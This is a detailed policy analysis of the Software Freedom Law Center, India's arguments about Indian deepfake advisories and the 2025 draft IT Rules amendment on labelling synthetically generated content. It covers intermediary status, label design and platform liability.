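# SFLC.in on deepfakes and India's rules on synthetically generated content

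## The deepfake advisories of 2023 and SFLC.in's call for labels in 2024

A deepfake is a picture, recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. India has no separate statute on deepfakes. Its government has acted against them through the duties of the platforms that carry them. It first issued advisories, which are letters reminding companies of existing law, and from October 2025 it turned to amending the rules for platforms. The Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in) agrees that deepfakes need regulating but has argued with the government over how to do it. SFLC.in is a donor-supported legal services organisation in New Delhi, registered as a society, whose lawyers, policy analysts, students and technologists work on privacy, free speech and free software.

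### How Indian law holds platforms responsible

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) defines an intermediary as a person who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of someone else, or provides a service with respect to that record. Instagram is an intermediary for the videos its users post, and so is the telecom company that carries them. Under section 79, an intermediary is not liable for its users' content if it meets certain conditions, a protection that lawyers call safe harbour. Broadly, a platform that hosts content must not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. It must also observe "due diligence" and, once it has "actual knowledge" of unlawful material, remove that material quickly.

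In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that actual knowledge means a court order or a notification from the government or its agency, and that either must rest on one of the grounds on which Article 19(2) of the Constitution allows the state to restrict speech. If any complaint were enough, a platform would have to judge each one itself and would carry the legal risk whenever it left something up. Its safest course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about, lawful or not. The judges reasoned that companies like Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and could hardly decide which of them were legitimate.

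Due diligence is a separate condition, which the government defines in the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is in charge of them. In *Complaints of Deepfake Technique* (2023), MeitY's written answer to parliament, minister of state Rajeev Chandrasekhar explained that an intermediary must make "reasonable efforts" to keep its users from posting certain kinds of content, and that it loses safe harbour if it fails in its due diligence. Rule 3(1)(b) lists eleven such kinds, including misinformation and the impersonation of another person. MeitY's position is that deepfakes are "misinformation powered by AI", so the list already covers them.

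According to MeitY's *Issue of Deepfakes in India* (2024), another parliamentary answer, a platform has 72 hours to resolve a user's complaint about prohibited content. The limit is 24 hours when a person complains of material that exposes their private parts, shows them nude or in a sexual act, or impersonates them, for instance through a morphed image. The platform has 36 hours to act on a court order or government notice.

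The 24-hour rule is hard to reconcile with *Shreya Singhal*, because a private complaint, without the backing of a court or official, is enough to put safe harbour at risk. The rule can fairly be defended when a woman finds her own face in a pornographic video, since she knows the video is false and the platform has little left to decide. That defence is much weaker when a politician complains that a satirical clip impersonates him.

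### The advisories of 7 November and 26 December 2023

In early November 2023, a video spread online that showed the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna on the body of Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media personality. Mandanna wrote that she was "really hurt" and wondered how she would have coped if it had happened to her at school. On 7 November, MeitY sent an advisory to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, as ThePrint reported in *Govt cracks down on deepfakes after viral Rashmika Mandanna 'video'*. The advisory cited rule 3(1)(b) and section 66D of the IT Act, on cheating by personation, and told the companies to take deepfakes down within 36 hours. The 36 hours began when someone reported the content, according to a news agency account in ThePrint's *All about deepfake tech*. MeitY had issued a similar advisory in February of that year, according to Outlook Business in *Centre sends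 out advisory to social media intermediaries over deepfakes*.

In its December answer to parliament, MeitY summarised what its advisories had asked of the large platforms. The platforms were to align their user agreements with the IT Rules and tell users what the rules forbid. They "may also" adopt technology to identify content that breaks the rules. They were to remove such content promptly on a court order, a government notice, or a complaint from the impersonated person. If they failed in due diligence, they would lose safe harbour.

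This appeared to be a reminder of existing law, but it stretched the 36-hour deadline in rule 3(1)(d). Under that rule, the period begins with a court order or a government notice, the two triggers the Supreme Court had accepted in *Shreya Singhal*. MeitY added a complaint from the impersonated person as a third. Chandrasekhar went further, telling the press that platforms must remove misinformation within 36 hours of a report from a user or the government. The difference hardly matters to victims of impersonation, who already had a faster 24-hour route. But on the minister's account, someone other than the victim could report a doctored speech and set off a deadline that rule 3(1)(d) reserves for courts and officials.

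The government had not decided whether it needed a new law. In late November 2023, Logically Facts' *Deepfake menace* reported that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had pointed to a need for legislation, while Chandrasekhar maintained that current rules let platforms deal with deepfakes "conclusively". Vaishnaw announced that regulations would follow, but JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted that there was no concrete draft by the end of the year, and the government issued another advisory instead.

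MeitY sent that advisory, dated 26 December 2023, to all intermediaries. MeitY's *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), an answer of 7 February 2024, lists its nine directions. Platforms had to tell users about prohibited content at first registration and regularly afterwards, "in particular, at every instance of login". They also had to warn users of the criminal penalties and state in their terms of service that platforms must report legal violations to the police. They had to let victims, or anyone acting for them, report violations easily within the app, and to obey the Grievance Appellate Committees, the government panels that hear appeals against a platform's handling of a complaint. One direction concerned advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps, not deepfakes.

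Two of the nine did more than remind platforms of existing rules. The IT Rules require platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting prohibited content, but MeitY now directed them to "ensure" that users did not post it, and spoke of "100% compliance". The earlier advisories had also left detection technology optional. MeitY now said that intermediaries should identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes, and did not mention any order or complaint that would first bring the content to their notice. A platform that took this literally would have to search its users' posts and decide for itself what was false, which is close to the role the Supreme Court had thought unworkable.

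The advisory had less force than MeitY implied when it wrote of intermediaries "automatically losing exemption from liability". Safe harbour is a defence that a platform raises when someone sues or prosecutes it, and a court then decides whether the platform met the conditions in the Act and the rules. The privacy professionals' association IAPP pointed out in 2024 that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, and a proposal to make them binding came only in 2026. Still, a company with offices and staff in India has reasons to obey a ministry that talks of prosecution.

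Soon after the Mandanna video, SFLC.in's founder, the lawyer Mishi Choudhary, told The Quint for *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Row* that "the law has not kept up" and that neither the police nor the courts had the training to deal with deepfakes. She did not discuss the advisory there. SFLC.in's recorded views on MeitY's actions begin in 2024.

### The AI advisories of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, with a general election weeks away, MeitY turned from how platforms handled posts to the AI tools themselves. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024) required anyone offering an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model to Indian users to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India". This requirement startled the industry. Companies had fifteen days to report what they had done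 to comply. Chandrasekhar then said on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms, not startups, although its wording contained no such limit.

Two weeks later, on 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped both the permission and the status report, and instead required a warning to users that the output might be unreliable (JSA, *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, 2024). Nachiappan, in *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024), read the reversal as a sign of an agile government. The law firm JSA welcomed the change but could not tell which legal provision allowed MeitY to issue such advisories, and so doubted whether anyone could enforce them.

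MeitY kept the part about deepfakes. In both versions, an intermediary whose software lets people create or modify text, audio or video that might serve as misinformation or a deepfake should label that material, or embed a permanent identifier or metadata in it (data inside the file that records how it was made). The label or metadata should show that the content came from that intermediary's tool. MeitY also wanted to trace people. The 1 March text refers to the user of the software and to the "first originator" of a deepfake, and JSA reads the 15 March version as extending this to whoever later altered the material. Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists eight recipients, including WhatsApp, Snap, the Indian platform ShareChat, and Microsoft, which received it because of OpenAI.

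### What SFLC.in asked for before the election

SFLC.in held a public discussion on AI and the election on 7 March 2024, between the two advisories. Its legal director, Prasanth Sugathan, argued there for regulation before the vote, as ThePrint reported in *Got a call from a big-time politician?*. He said regulation usually trails technology, but in an election "we cannot take any chances because what is at stake is democracy itself". He did not object to politicians using AI to reach voters, but he wanted voters to know about it, and "that's where labelling comes in". A few weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down anonymous donations to political parties in the electoral bonds judgment, and he thought this put the need for transparency beyond debate. He said the Election Commission of India, the constitutional body that runs elections, had to act at once: "if they don't do it now,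 I think it's a lost bet."

Letters followed the same month, and SFLC.in published them as *Joint Letters to ECI and Platform Companies on Generative AI* (2024). Access Now, the Internet Freedom Foundation, SFLC.in and 26 individual citizens signed the letter to the Election Commission. The Internet Freedom Foundation, SFLC.in and individual citizens signed the letters to Google, Meta, Snap, X and OpenAI. The letters all contain the same three demands. Platforms should identify the systemic risks they pose to the electoral process and strengthen their internal processes to reduce them. They should set up an internal election task force covering cybersecurity, threat disruption, content moderation and disinformation. They should also adopt "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigation measures" against the risks of generative AI and manipulated media.

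For the third demand the signatories suggested five measures:

- access to official information on how the election works
- media literacy initiatives
- fact-checking labels and more context
- tools that help users judge where information comes from
- making generative AI and manipulated media "clearly distinguishable for users and labelled as such"

Much of this language is close to the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest platforms to assess and mitigate the risks they create. The signatories' approach differed from MeitY's. They proposed no new takedown deadline and no proactive search for false content, and they let platforms choose among the measures, which "may include" the five. The two sides were closest on labels, but SFLC.in and its co-signatories asked for something a viewer can see, while MeitY would accept invisible metadata instead. MeitY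 also wanted the marking to be traceable to the person who made the content, a purpose the letters don't mention.

In the letters, the signatories also reminded each company of the 24-hour rule for sexual and impersonating images, and warned that failure to remove such content expeditiously "would strip intermediaries from the safe harbour protection". They listed possible offences, including identity theft, voyeurism and defamation. So in March 2024 SFLC.in was itself using the threat of liability to press platforms to act, though only on a narrow class of content in which the victim is usually identifiable and the harm clear.

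OpenAI received this warning in the same words as Meta and Google, but the wording suits it poorly. Meta hosts videos that other people upload, whereas OpenAI's models produce text or images in response to a user's request. It is far from obvious that a company doing this stores or transmits a record "on behalf of another person", or that it neither selects nor modifies the content. If OpenAI is not an intermediary, it has no safe harbour to lose, and the due diligence rules do not apply to it. The signatories did not address this question, and neither had MeitY when it sent its advisories to Microsoft with OpenAI in mind. The question arose again with the 2025 draft.

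Labels also depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose firm The Indian Deepfaker produces synthetic media for campaigns, said at an SFLC.in event that his products carry a label or watermark, or the voice agent announces that it is an AI avatar. But he said political clients had also asked him to make clones of their opponents saying things they had never said, and a client who wants that will not want a label on it. In an interview that SFLC.in summarised as *Mishi Choudhary in Conversation With Economic Times on AI, Deepfake and Elections*, Choudhary said that the tools for making deepfakes are cheap and easy to use, while the tools for combating them remain out of reach. Labels can show voters that an avatar of their own candidate is artificial. They do much less against deliberate forgeries, which have to be countered mainly through the letters'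 other suggestions, especially fact-checking.

On 6 May 2024, shortly before the third phase of voting, the Election Commission took a different course from the letter's and directed political parties, rather than platforms, to remove AI-generated disinformation within three hours. *Electoral Disinformation Thrives in an Unregulated AI Landscape* (Countercurrents, 2025) judged the enforcement inconsistent and ineffective because the directive had no clear legal penalties and official party accounts had themselves shared deepfakes.

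At the end of that month, according to SFLC.in's summary, *Deepfakes in poll season*, Choudhary told India Today that two government advisories on the deployment of AI "lacked concrete inputs" for putting them into effect, and she called for "a more thoughtful regulation" that would not impede innovation. The summary does not name the advisories. They are almost certainly those of 1 and 15 March 2024, because the 2023 advisories dealt with user content, not the deployment of AI, and IAPP also counted the March pair as India's two advisories on AI.

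The texts support her criticism. JSA found that even the revised version did not define when a model is "unreliable" or specify which forms of labelling were acceptable. The same complaint could be made about SFLC.in's letters, which are no more exact about what a label should look like or how much editing makes a picture "manipulated". But the signatories were only making a request, whereas MeitY was threatening prosecution. Companies facing that threat needed to know what label would comply, and they got no specification until the 2025 draft.

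## The October 2025 draft: what counts as synthetic and who can be regulated

On 22 October 2025, MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules and gave the public until 6 November to comment. Unlike the advisories, an amendment would bind platforms once it came into force. According to Daily Excelsior's *Govt Proposes Tweaks In IT Rules; Moots Labelling, Markers For AI-Generated Content*, MeitY reasoned that generative AI tools had become widely available and that people could misuse them to spread misinformation, manipulate elections or impersonate others. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2025) reported that the explanatory note's concerns included damage to reputations and financial fraud. Outlook Business (2025) described the draft as part of an effort towards an "open, safe, trusted, and accountable Internet", and mentioned a deepfake video of the finance minister, Nirmala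 Sitharaman, from that August.

The draft depended on a new legal term, "synthetically generated information" (SGI). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) defines SGI as information "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource" that "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Services that let people make SGI would have to label it, and the largest social media platforms would have to ask uploaders whether their content is SGI and check their answers.

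In its *Comments on the Draft Amendments to the IT Rules, 2021*, SFLC.in called MeitY's aim "commendable" and agreed that deepfakes need urgent regulation, but it called the solution "impractical and overbroad" and wanted a "grounded and targeted" one. It began by asking whether MeitY had the legal power to regulate AI companies through the IT Rules.

### Are generative AI services intermediaries?

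The argument runs as follows:

1. An intermediary stores or transmits records for someone else or, in the words of section 2(1)(w) of the IT Act, "provides any service with respect to that record".
2. Under section 2(1)(za), an originator is a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message to someone else, or causes this to happen. The term "does not include an intermediary".
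3. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Claude generate content from their users' prompts. They do not simply host or transmit it.
4. An intermediary cannot generate content on its own, so these services are not intermediaries and the IT Rules do not apply to them.
5. The IT Rules are subordinate to the IT Act. If the government wants to bring these services in, Parliament has to amend the Act.

The point about Parliament is sound, because a ministry cannot use rules made under a statute to widen the statute's terms. Officials seem to accept a similar limit on safe harbour. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reports that the government was considering withdrawing this protection from platforms that rank posts by algorithm, and that sources said doing so would require an amendment to the Act.

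The claim that an intermediary cannot generate content is less secure. SFLC.in inferred it from the contrast between the definitions of "intermediary" and "originator", neither of which contains such a rule. But the definitions overlap, since both cover storing and transmitting, and the Act deals with this by excluding intermediaries from the definition of originator. So one has to decide whether OpenAI is an intermediary before deciding whether it is an originator, and the fact that ChatGPT generates text does not settle the matter.

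The words "provides any service with respect to that record" cause more trouble. Suppose someone uploads a holiday photograph to an editing site and asks it to remove a stranger from the background. The site is providing a service with respect to the user's record, so it fits the definition quite naturally, even if it uses generative AI to fill the gap. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem about Delhi has supplied only a prompt. One could call the prompt the record and the poem the service, but this reading is strained because the poem is a new record that the user never had. SFLC.in's argument is therefore fairly strong for tools that start from a prompt but weak for tools that edit what a user uploads, and MeitY's draft covered both.

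The definition of an originator includes a person who "causes" a message to be generated, as a user does by asking for a fake video of a minister. On this view, the user is the originator and the AI company merely works on the user's behalf, as a print shop does. The comparison is limited because a print shop doesn't write what it prints, and a user can cause an output without being the only one responsible for it. IT for Change (2025), an Indian non-profit that also commented on the draft, argued that a model's output is "inextricably shaped" by its developer's choices of training data, model weights and parameters.

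A Calcutta High Court ruling gives SFLC.in's view some support but does not settle the question. The online marketplace IndiaMart brought the case against OpenAI. According to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?*, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur took the preliminary view that ChatGPT's generative qualities make it an originator rather than an intermediary. He called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for a trial with technical and expert evidence.

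The government has avoided a general answer. When the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries, the minister of state Jitin Prasada told the lower house of parliament on 29 July 2026 that the status of an AI service depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law, as Outlook India (2026) reported. Prasada's reply rules out SFLC.in's blanket exclusion of generative AI, but it also means MeitY cannot assume that a rule for intermediaries applies to ChatGPT.

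SFLC.in headed this part of its comments "Legally Infeasible and Invalid", but "invalid" is too strong. The draft from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology applies the labelling duty "where an intermediary offers a computer resource" that can make synthetically generated information, and it does not change the definition of an intermediary. If ChatGPT is not an intermediary, the duty is still lawful but does not apply to ChatGPT. Nishith Desai Associates seem to have read the draft this way, as they observed that generative AI platforms did not appear to have obligations similar to those of intermediaries.

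The duty would still have had some effect. X is an intermediary for its users' posts and also offers a chatbot, Grok, so MeitY would have had a better case for applying the rule there. An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests that a platform may keep its intermediary status if it only hosts an AI tool that an independent company develops and operates, but treats a platform's own AI as a separate case. If SFLC.in is right about the law, the draft would have covered some AI tools on social media but missed the best-known AI companies.

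IT for Change worried that if the draft did cover AI companies as intermediaries, they might claim safe harbour for their own models' output merely because they had attached the required labels. Section 79 offers some protection against this, since it covers only third-party information, but a company could still try the argument. This is a reason for Parliament not to simply add AI companies to the definition of an intermediary, the most obvious way to make the amendment SFLC.in described. IT for Change instead wanted a separate AI law and an express statement that content-generating services have no safe harbour. According to Outlook Business, by July 2026 the government was examining whether AI companies should have safe harbour, as part of its work on a proposed AI law.

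SFLC.in's 2025 argument conflicts with its 2024 warning to OpenAI about losing safe harbour. The warning could make sense for material that OpenAI stores for its users, such as conversations they share through public links. But the two positions are incompatible for text that ChatGPT generates, and the 2025 position is legally sounder.

### How much the definition would catch

SFLC.in also objected that the definition covered "all instances where a computer resource had any role" in generating or modifying information. Its examples were editing, enhancing or upscaling content (upscaling means raising a picture's resolution) and rewriting or summarising text. It expected platforms to censor too much because they would be unsure what the definition covered.

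This account of the definition omits the requirement that the information "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". Because of that requirement, a cartoon drawn with software is not SGI. But the requirement excludes less than one might expect, because material can meet it without deceiving anyone. Honest material usually appears authentic because it is authentic. Four cases show the effect.

If a wedding photographer brightens a dark picture on a computer, the result is SGI on a literal reading, because she has modified the picture and it looks authentic. A lawyer could reply that the definition covers only alterations that make a picture look authentic, and brightening does not. This narrower reading suits MeitY's stated concern with deepfakes, and a court might well adopt it. But a company that could lose safe harbour if the court disagreed would be unwise to rely on it.

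SFLC.in's objection to the draft is strongest in the case of a student who has an AI tool condense a government report. Software has generated the text, and a good summary appears to be true. A summary openly labelled as machine-made might not appear "authentic", since that word concerns where something comes from, but it would still appear "true". SFLC.in had grounds to apply the draft to text, because officials said that it covered text, video and audio and was not limited to photorealistic content, according to Forbes India's *Label Fable* (2025).

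Nobody could reasonably believe that a satirical video of a cabinet minister singing film songs on the moon is authentic, so it falls outside the definition, and SFLC.in's "all instances" is wrong. Nishith Desai Associates agreed that clear parody might be exempt, but thought the status of satire, adaptations and re-enactments was uncertain and noted that the platform might have to decide. A reviewer who doesn't follow Indian politics, or who sees only ten seconds of a longer sketch, may decide wrongly.

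A caller uses AI to imitate a son's voice and asks the mother for money. The cloned voice is SGI on any reading, as it should be. But the draft put it in the same category as the wedding photograph and required a label on both. A fraudster will look for a tool that adds no label, or run one on his own computer.

So the definition excluded the clearest satire and covered the fraud, but it also covered two harmless things that people do every day. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, largely agreed. It thought that "modified or altered" covered media edited with filters or graphic design, and that "reasonably" was too subjective.

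It is less clear whether this breadth would have led to over-removal. The draft required SGI to be labelled, but not to be removed unless it was also unlawful. The brightened photograph would more likely have been labelled needlessly than removed, and Nishith Desai Associates expected such labels to tire users until they stopped noticing labels at all. Platforms might remove too much if they are liable for SGI they failed to label, because deleting a doubtful post may be easier than investigating it. The Takshashila Institution made that connection explicitly. SFLC.in's prediction is therefore plausible, but it depends on the liability provisions as much as on the definition.

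WITNESS (2025), an international organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights, shared the objection and drafted an alternative. Content would count as synthetic only if automated processes materially influenced its form or meaning and it was "intended, or reasonably likely, to mislead users as to its origin or authenticity". WITNESS also exempted assisted editing, translation and captioning, along with satire and journalism that make their context clear. This wording gives the right result for the photograph, the satire and the cloned voice. Whether the summary counted as synthetic would depend on whether the student passed it off as her own work, which seems sensible.

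The consumer group CUTS International, by contrast, welcomed the definition as "broad and technology-neutral" in its submission to MeitY, *Comments on the Draft amendments* (Banerjee, 2025). It asked MeitY to keep the definition with two changes. The first would add the words "or any part thereof" to cover real footage with a fake element. The second would replace "reasonably appears" with "intended to appear authentic or true", to protect satire and put responsibility on creators. But the new test would still cover the wedding photograph, since the photographer intends her picture to look authentic. Platforms can also examine a file much more easily than they can determine its creator's intent. Banerjee acknowledged that intent is hard to establish at scale, and proposed guidelines with examples of harmful and harmless content. Those examples would probably help more than the change of wording.

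MeitY's final version narrowed the definition, excluding plain text and routine edits such as brightening a photograph (Nishith Desai Associates, 2026).

### The missing provisions on specific harms

SFLC.in also complained that MeitY had written the draft to combat deepfakes and misinformation but had included no measures specifically to prevent those harms or help their victims. The draft would instead regulate the whole range of synthetic content.

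It preferred an advisory that the Election Commission issued on 24 October, two days after the draft. The advisory required parties and candidates to label synthetic campaign material. They could not use unlawful content that misrepresented a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, and they had to take such content down within three hours of noticing it or receiving a report. They also had to keep records of who made their AI-generated material and when.

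The advisory is more precise about the wrong it addresses. But the Election Commission was dealing with known parties and candidates, who can reasonably keep a record of each campaign video, while MeitY was writing rules for platforms that carry posts from millions of strangers. Precise wording also had not guaranteed results, since observers had found that the Commission's similar three-hour direction in 2024 was enforced inconsistently.

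MeitY had a partial answer to SFLC.in in another clause of the draft, which provided that references in the IT Rules to "information" used to commit an unlawful act include SGI. Existing duties on impersonation, obscenity and other unlawful material would therefore apply to deepfakes. Banerjee gave the example of a sexual deepfake made without consent, which the rules already prohibited as obscene or sexually explicit material. The clause created no new category of unlawful content, and victims of intimate or impersonating images already had the 24-hour complaint route.

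SFLC.in was right that the draft gave victims little they did not already have, although the rules as a whole did not ignore them. Its complaint works better as a criticism of the draft's main new duty, which was to attach notices to synthetic content. A woman who finds a sexual deepfake of herself gains nothing from a notice that it is synthetic, and the duty applied equally to pictures that hurt nobody.

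The other critics drew different conclusions from this. WITNESS wanted MeitY to delete the clause on unlawful information, clarify India's existing laws on defamation, fraud, sexual exploitation and elections, and develop a separate, risk-based transparency law. IT for Change attributed much of the harm to how fast platforms spread a fake. It asked for "circuit breaker" measures to slow harmful synthetic posts, audits of recommendation algorithms and more trained human moderators. The Takshashila Institution doubted that India needed new rules at all, because the law already punished the crimes people commit with deepfakes, and suggested that better enforcement might cost less.

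In November 2026, Business Standard reported that officials were likely to propose letting people ask a platform directly to remove a deepfake or non-consensual image of themselves, the kind of measure SFLC.in had found missing. One official said that removing most such content required a police complaint or a court order. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint route already in the IT Rules, unless officials had concluded that the route did not work.

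## The October 2025 draft: labels, user declarations and platform liability

The draft put its two labelling duties in separate rules. Proposed rule 3(3) covered the tools for making SGI. Proposed rule 4(1A) covered significant social media intermediaries, meaning platforms above a set number of Indian users, regardless of which tools those users had used.

### The 10% label

Rule 3(3) of the draft from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology required a service to "ensure" that all SGI made with its tool carried a prominent label or a "permanent unique metadata or identifier". The label or identifier had to cover at least 10% of the visual display or, for audio, come "during the initial ten percent of its duration". It also had to show immediately that the content was synthetic and came from the service's tool. The service could not enable anyone to modify, suppress or remove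 it.

A label covering 10% of a high-definition frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) would be 108 pixels high if it ran across the full width, enough to hide a line of subtitles. The first 10% of a 60-second audio clip is six seconds, and of an hour-long podcast, six minutes. The draft did not specify whether a spoken notice had to fill that time or only fall within it. The word "during" suggests that a two-second announcement at the start would be enough, though a cautious company might not rely on that. It is also unclear what 10% of the surface means for a chatbot's written answer.

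The draft required a mark that people could see or hear even if a company used metadata instead of a label, because the metadata or identifier also had to be "visibly displayed or made audible". MeitY's March 2024 advisories had let companies use hidden metadata instead of a label.

SFLC.in listed the 10% figure under the heading "Rigid Requirements" but did not explain what was wrong with it. Other groups gave reasons. WITNESS's *Submission on the Draft Amendments to IT Rules, 2021* (2025) called the overlay "impractical, inaccessible, and incompatible with existing global standards" and proposed a marker suited to the content, such as a notice at the start. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, thought a fixed size would spoil the user's experience and burden small platforms and creators.

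There is a case for some minimum label size, however. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, found that Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in a post's description, where a viewer needs one or two clicks to find them. A size rule would prevent that, but the label need not cover a tenth of the picture. MeitY eventually replaced the one-tenth minimum with a requirement that labels be prominent, according to Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*.

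### Whether a label can be permanent

SFLC.in's main objection to rule 3(3) was that keeping identifiers permanent across platforms is "not technically feasible". It added that MeitY had not specified what measures a company should take. The rule can still be called rigid because the draft fixed the label's size, even though it left the technology open.

How easily a mark can be removed depends on where it is. Anyone can crop a marked strip off the edge of a picture and keep the other 90%. Metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, so a screenshot, which copies only what is on the screen, doesn't include it. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that just saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere could also remove the metadata.

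The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the best-known standard for signed metadata. C2PA acknowledges in its security documentation that the standard does not protect against complete removal of the metadata. The signature shows whether someone has tampered with the metadata, but if a file has none, there is no way to tell from the file whether it was removed. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter removal, a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, so people would need to attach it to genuine photographs too.

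An invisible watermark is harder to lose. It consists of pixel changes that are too slight to notice but that software can detect, so a screenshot may well preserve it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the robustness of SynthID, Google's image watermark, above 99% against common edits, but concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who knows how the system works. Such an attacker can alter the image until the software no longer recognises the pattern.

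In November 2024, MeitY set up a committee on deepfakes, made up mostly of officials and academics. In *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024), the Delhi High Court ordered the committee to hear from platforms, telecom companies, victims and websites that provide deepfakes. According to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025), Meta told the committee in January 2025, nine months before the draft, that sophisticated actors could easily remove watermarks or labels and that society could not depend on a single actor to solve the problem.

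Meta has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but C2PA's own documentation supports Meta's point about removal, and cropping a picture takes no sophistication. SFLC.in later cited Meta's evidence in its *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). DSCI, which sat on the committee, told MeitY in its comments on the 2025 draft that watermarking and provenance tools were immature and "easily bypassed".

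Platforms often remove the metadata themselves. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools, and 15 of the files carried machine-readable signals. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded them again where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools detect, including SynthID.

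SFLC.in was therefore right about metadata, but its objection is weaker for watermarks. A Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), *Media Integrity and Authentication*, recommends combining metadata with watermarks. The watermark carries an identification number that a platform can use to retrieve the signed metadata record after someone has stripped it from the file. The combination should last longer than metadata alone, but it is not permanent.

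It is less certain that the draft required permanence in SFLC.in's sense. The ban on removal applied only to the service whose tool had made the content, and it forbade that service to "enable" removal. A company could comply by not offering a button that deletes the label, and would not obviously be liable for a stranger's screenshot. But the company also had to "ensure" that the content carried a label or a "permanent" identifier, and a court could read that as requiring one that lasts. An editing app would face a further risk because its crop tool arguably enables removal. This uncertainty gave SFLC.in good reason to ask for specific measures.

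The draft also did not clearly stop a social media platform from stripping another company's metadata during an upload, a gap SFLC.in did not mention. Platforms did this in the September 2026 test. WITNESS wanted platforms to have a duty to preserve such data.

### User declarations and verification

Suppose a user uploads a video in which a chief minister seems to announce her resignation. Under rule 4(1A), a large platform would have had to do the following before the video appeared:

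1. Ask the user to declare whether the video is SGI.
2. Check the answer with "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", which could include automated tools, taking account of the content's nature, format and source.
3. Display a clear and prominent label if either the declaration or the check confirmed that the video was synthetic. The draft set no size for this label.

Under a further clause, the platform would be "deemed to have failed to exercise due diligence" if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" SGI that broke the rules. It could then lose safe harbour.

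SFLC.in's argument starts from the words "failed to act upon". If a platform can lose its legal protection through inaction, it will look for synthetic content before anyone complains, and it will have a reason to hold back whatever it cannot confidently classify. SFLC.in therefore expected platforms to "over-monitor, excessively interfere, and pre-censor".

SFLC.in quoted the clause in full but left "knowingly" out of its argument. If that word applies only to "permitted", a platform is at fault for failing to act on a deepfake it never noticed. The grammar favours applying it to all three verbs, so that the platform must have known about the deepfake, because an adverb before a series of verbs with the same subject and object normally applies to the whole series. To "act upon" something also implies having learned of it, and a court would probably prefer this reading because it is closer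 to *Shreya Singhal*.

The clause seems carelessly drafted. It applied when a platform "becomes aware" that it had knowingly done these things, but a platform that did them knowingly would already be aware. This inconsistency is some evidence against relying on the word "knowingly", but it seems too weak a reason to ignore it.

Even on the favourable reading, "knowingly" would have protected platforms less than it appears to, because the draft did not limit knowledge to a court order or government notice. If a platform's detector rated the resignation video 60% likely to be synthetic and the platform published it without a label, a prosecutor could argue that it knew. Rule 4(1A) required platforms to check, and the more a platform checked, the more it could be said to know. An explanation attached to the rule also required platforms to "ensure" that no SGI went out without a declaration or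 label, with no mention of knowledge.

SFLC.in understated its case on monitoring by presenting it as something platforms would do out of fear. The draft itself required monitoring, because a platform cannot verify a user's declaration without examining the upload. DSCI recognised this more clearly, warning that the rule risked amounting to pre-screening and might conflict with the Supreme Court's interpretation of actual knowledge.

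Monitoring need not lead to censorship, since a platform could label a harmless video if it was unsure whether the video was synthetic. SFLC.in's fear of censorship is more plausible for a video that might also be unlawful, such as a satirical clip that a minister could call impersonation, because deleting it would be safer for the platform.

Under another clause, a platform that removed content in the prohibited categories, on a complaint or as part of its "reasonable efforts", would not breach the safe harbour conditions against selecting or modifying content. The draft gave no matching protection to a platform that honestly judged a video lawful and left it up. WITNESS thought this would encourage removals. It wanted to limit the protection to platforms acting in good faith on verified complaints, and wanted users to get notice and an appeal where feasible.

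Most users, however, are more likely to be harmed by a false label than by removal. If a detector wrongly flagged one genuine video in a hundred, a platform receiving a million genuine videos a day would falsely label 10,000 of them. Some might show real police violence, and officials could point to the label to dismiss the footage. WITNESS, which runs a rapid response service for suspected deepfakes, reported that detection tools are inconsistent and prone to such errors.

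### The case for making platforms check

IT for Change's *Submission on the Draft Amendments* (2025) gives the best argument for going beyond declarations, which is that people who want to deceive others will not declare their content. It also cites research that when a platform labels some misinformation, people tend to find the unlabelled misinformation more accurate. A system that relied on honest declarations could therefore make a forger's unlabelled video more convincing. IT for Change accepted that detection is needed but considered it inaccurate at scale, and feared that platforms would use compliance with an imperfect technical duty as an excuse for circulating harmful content.

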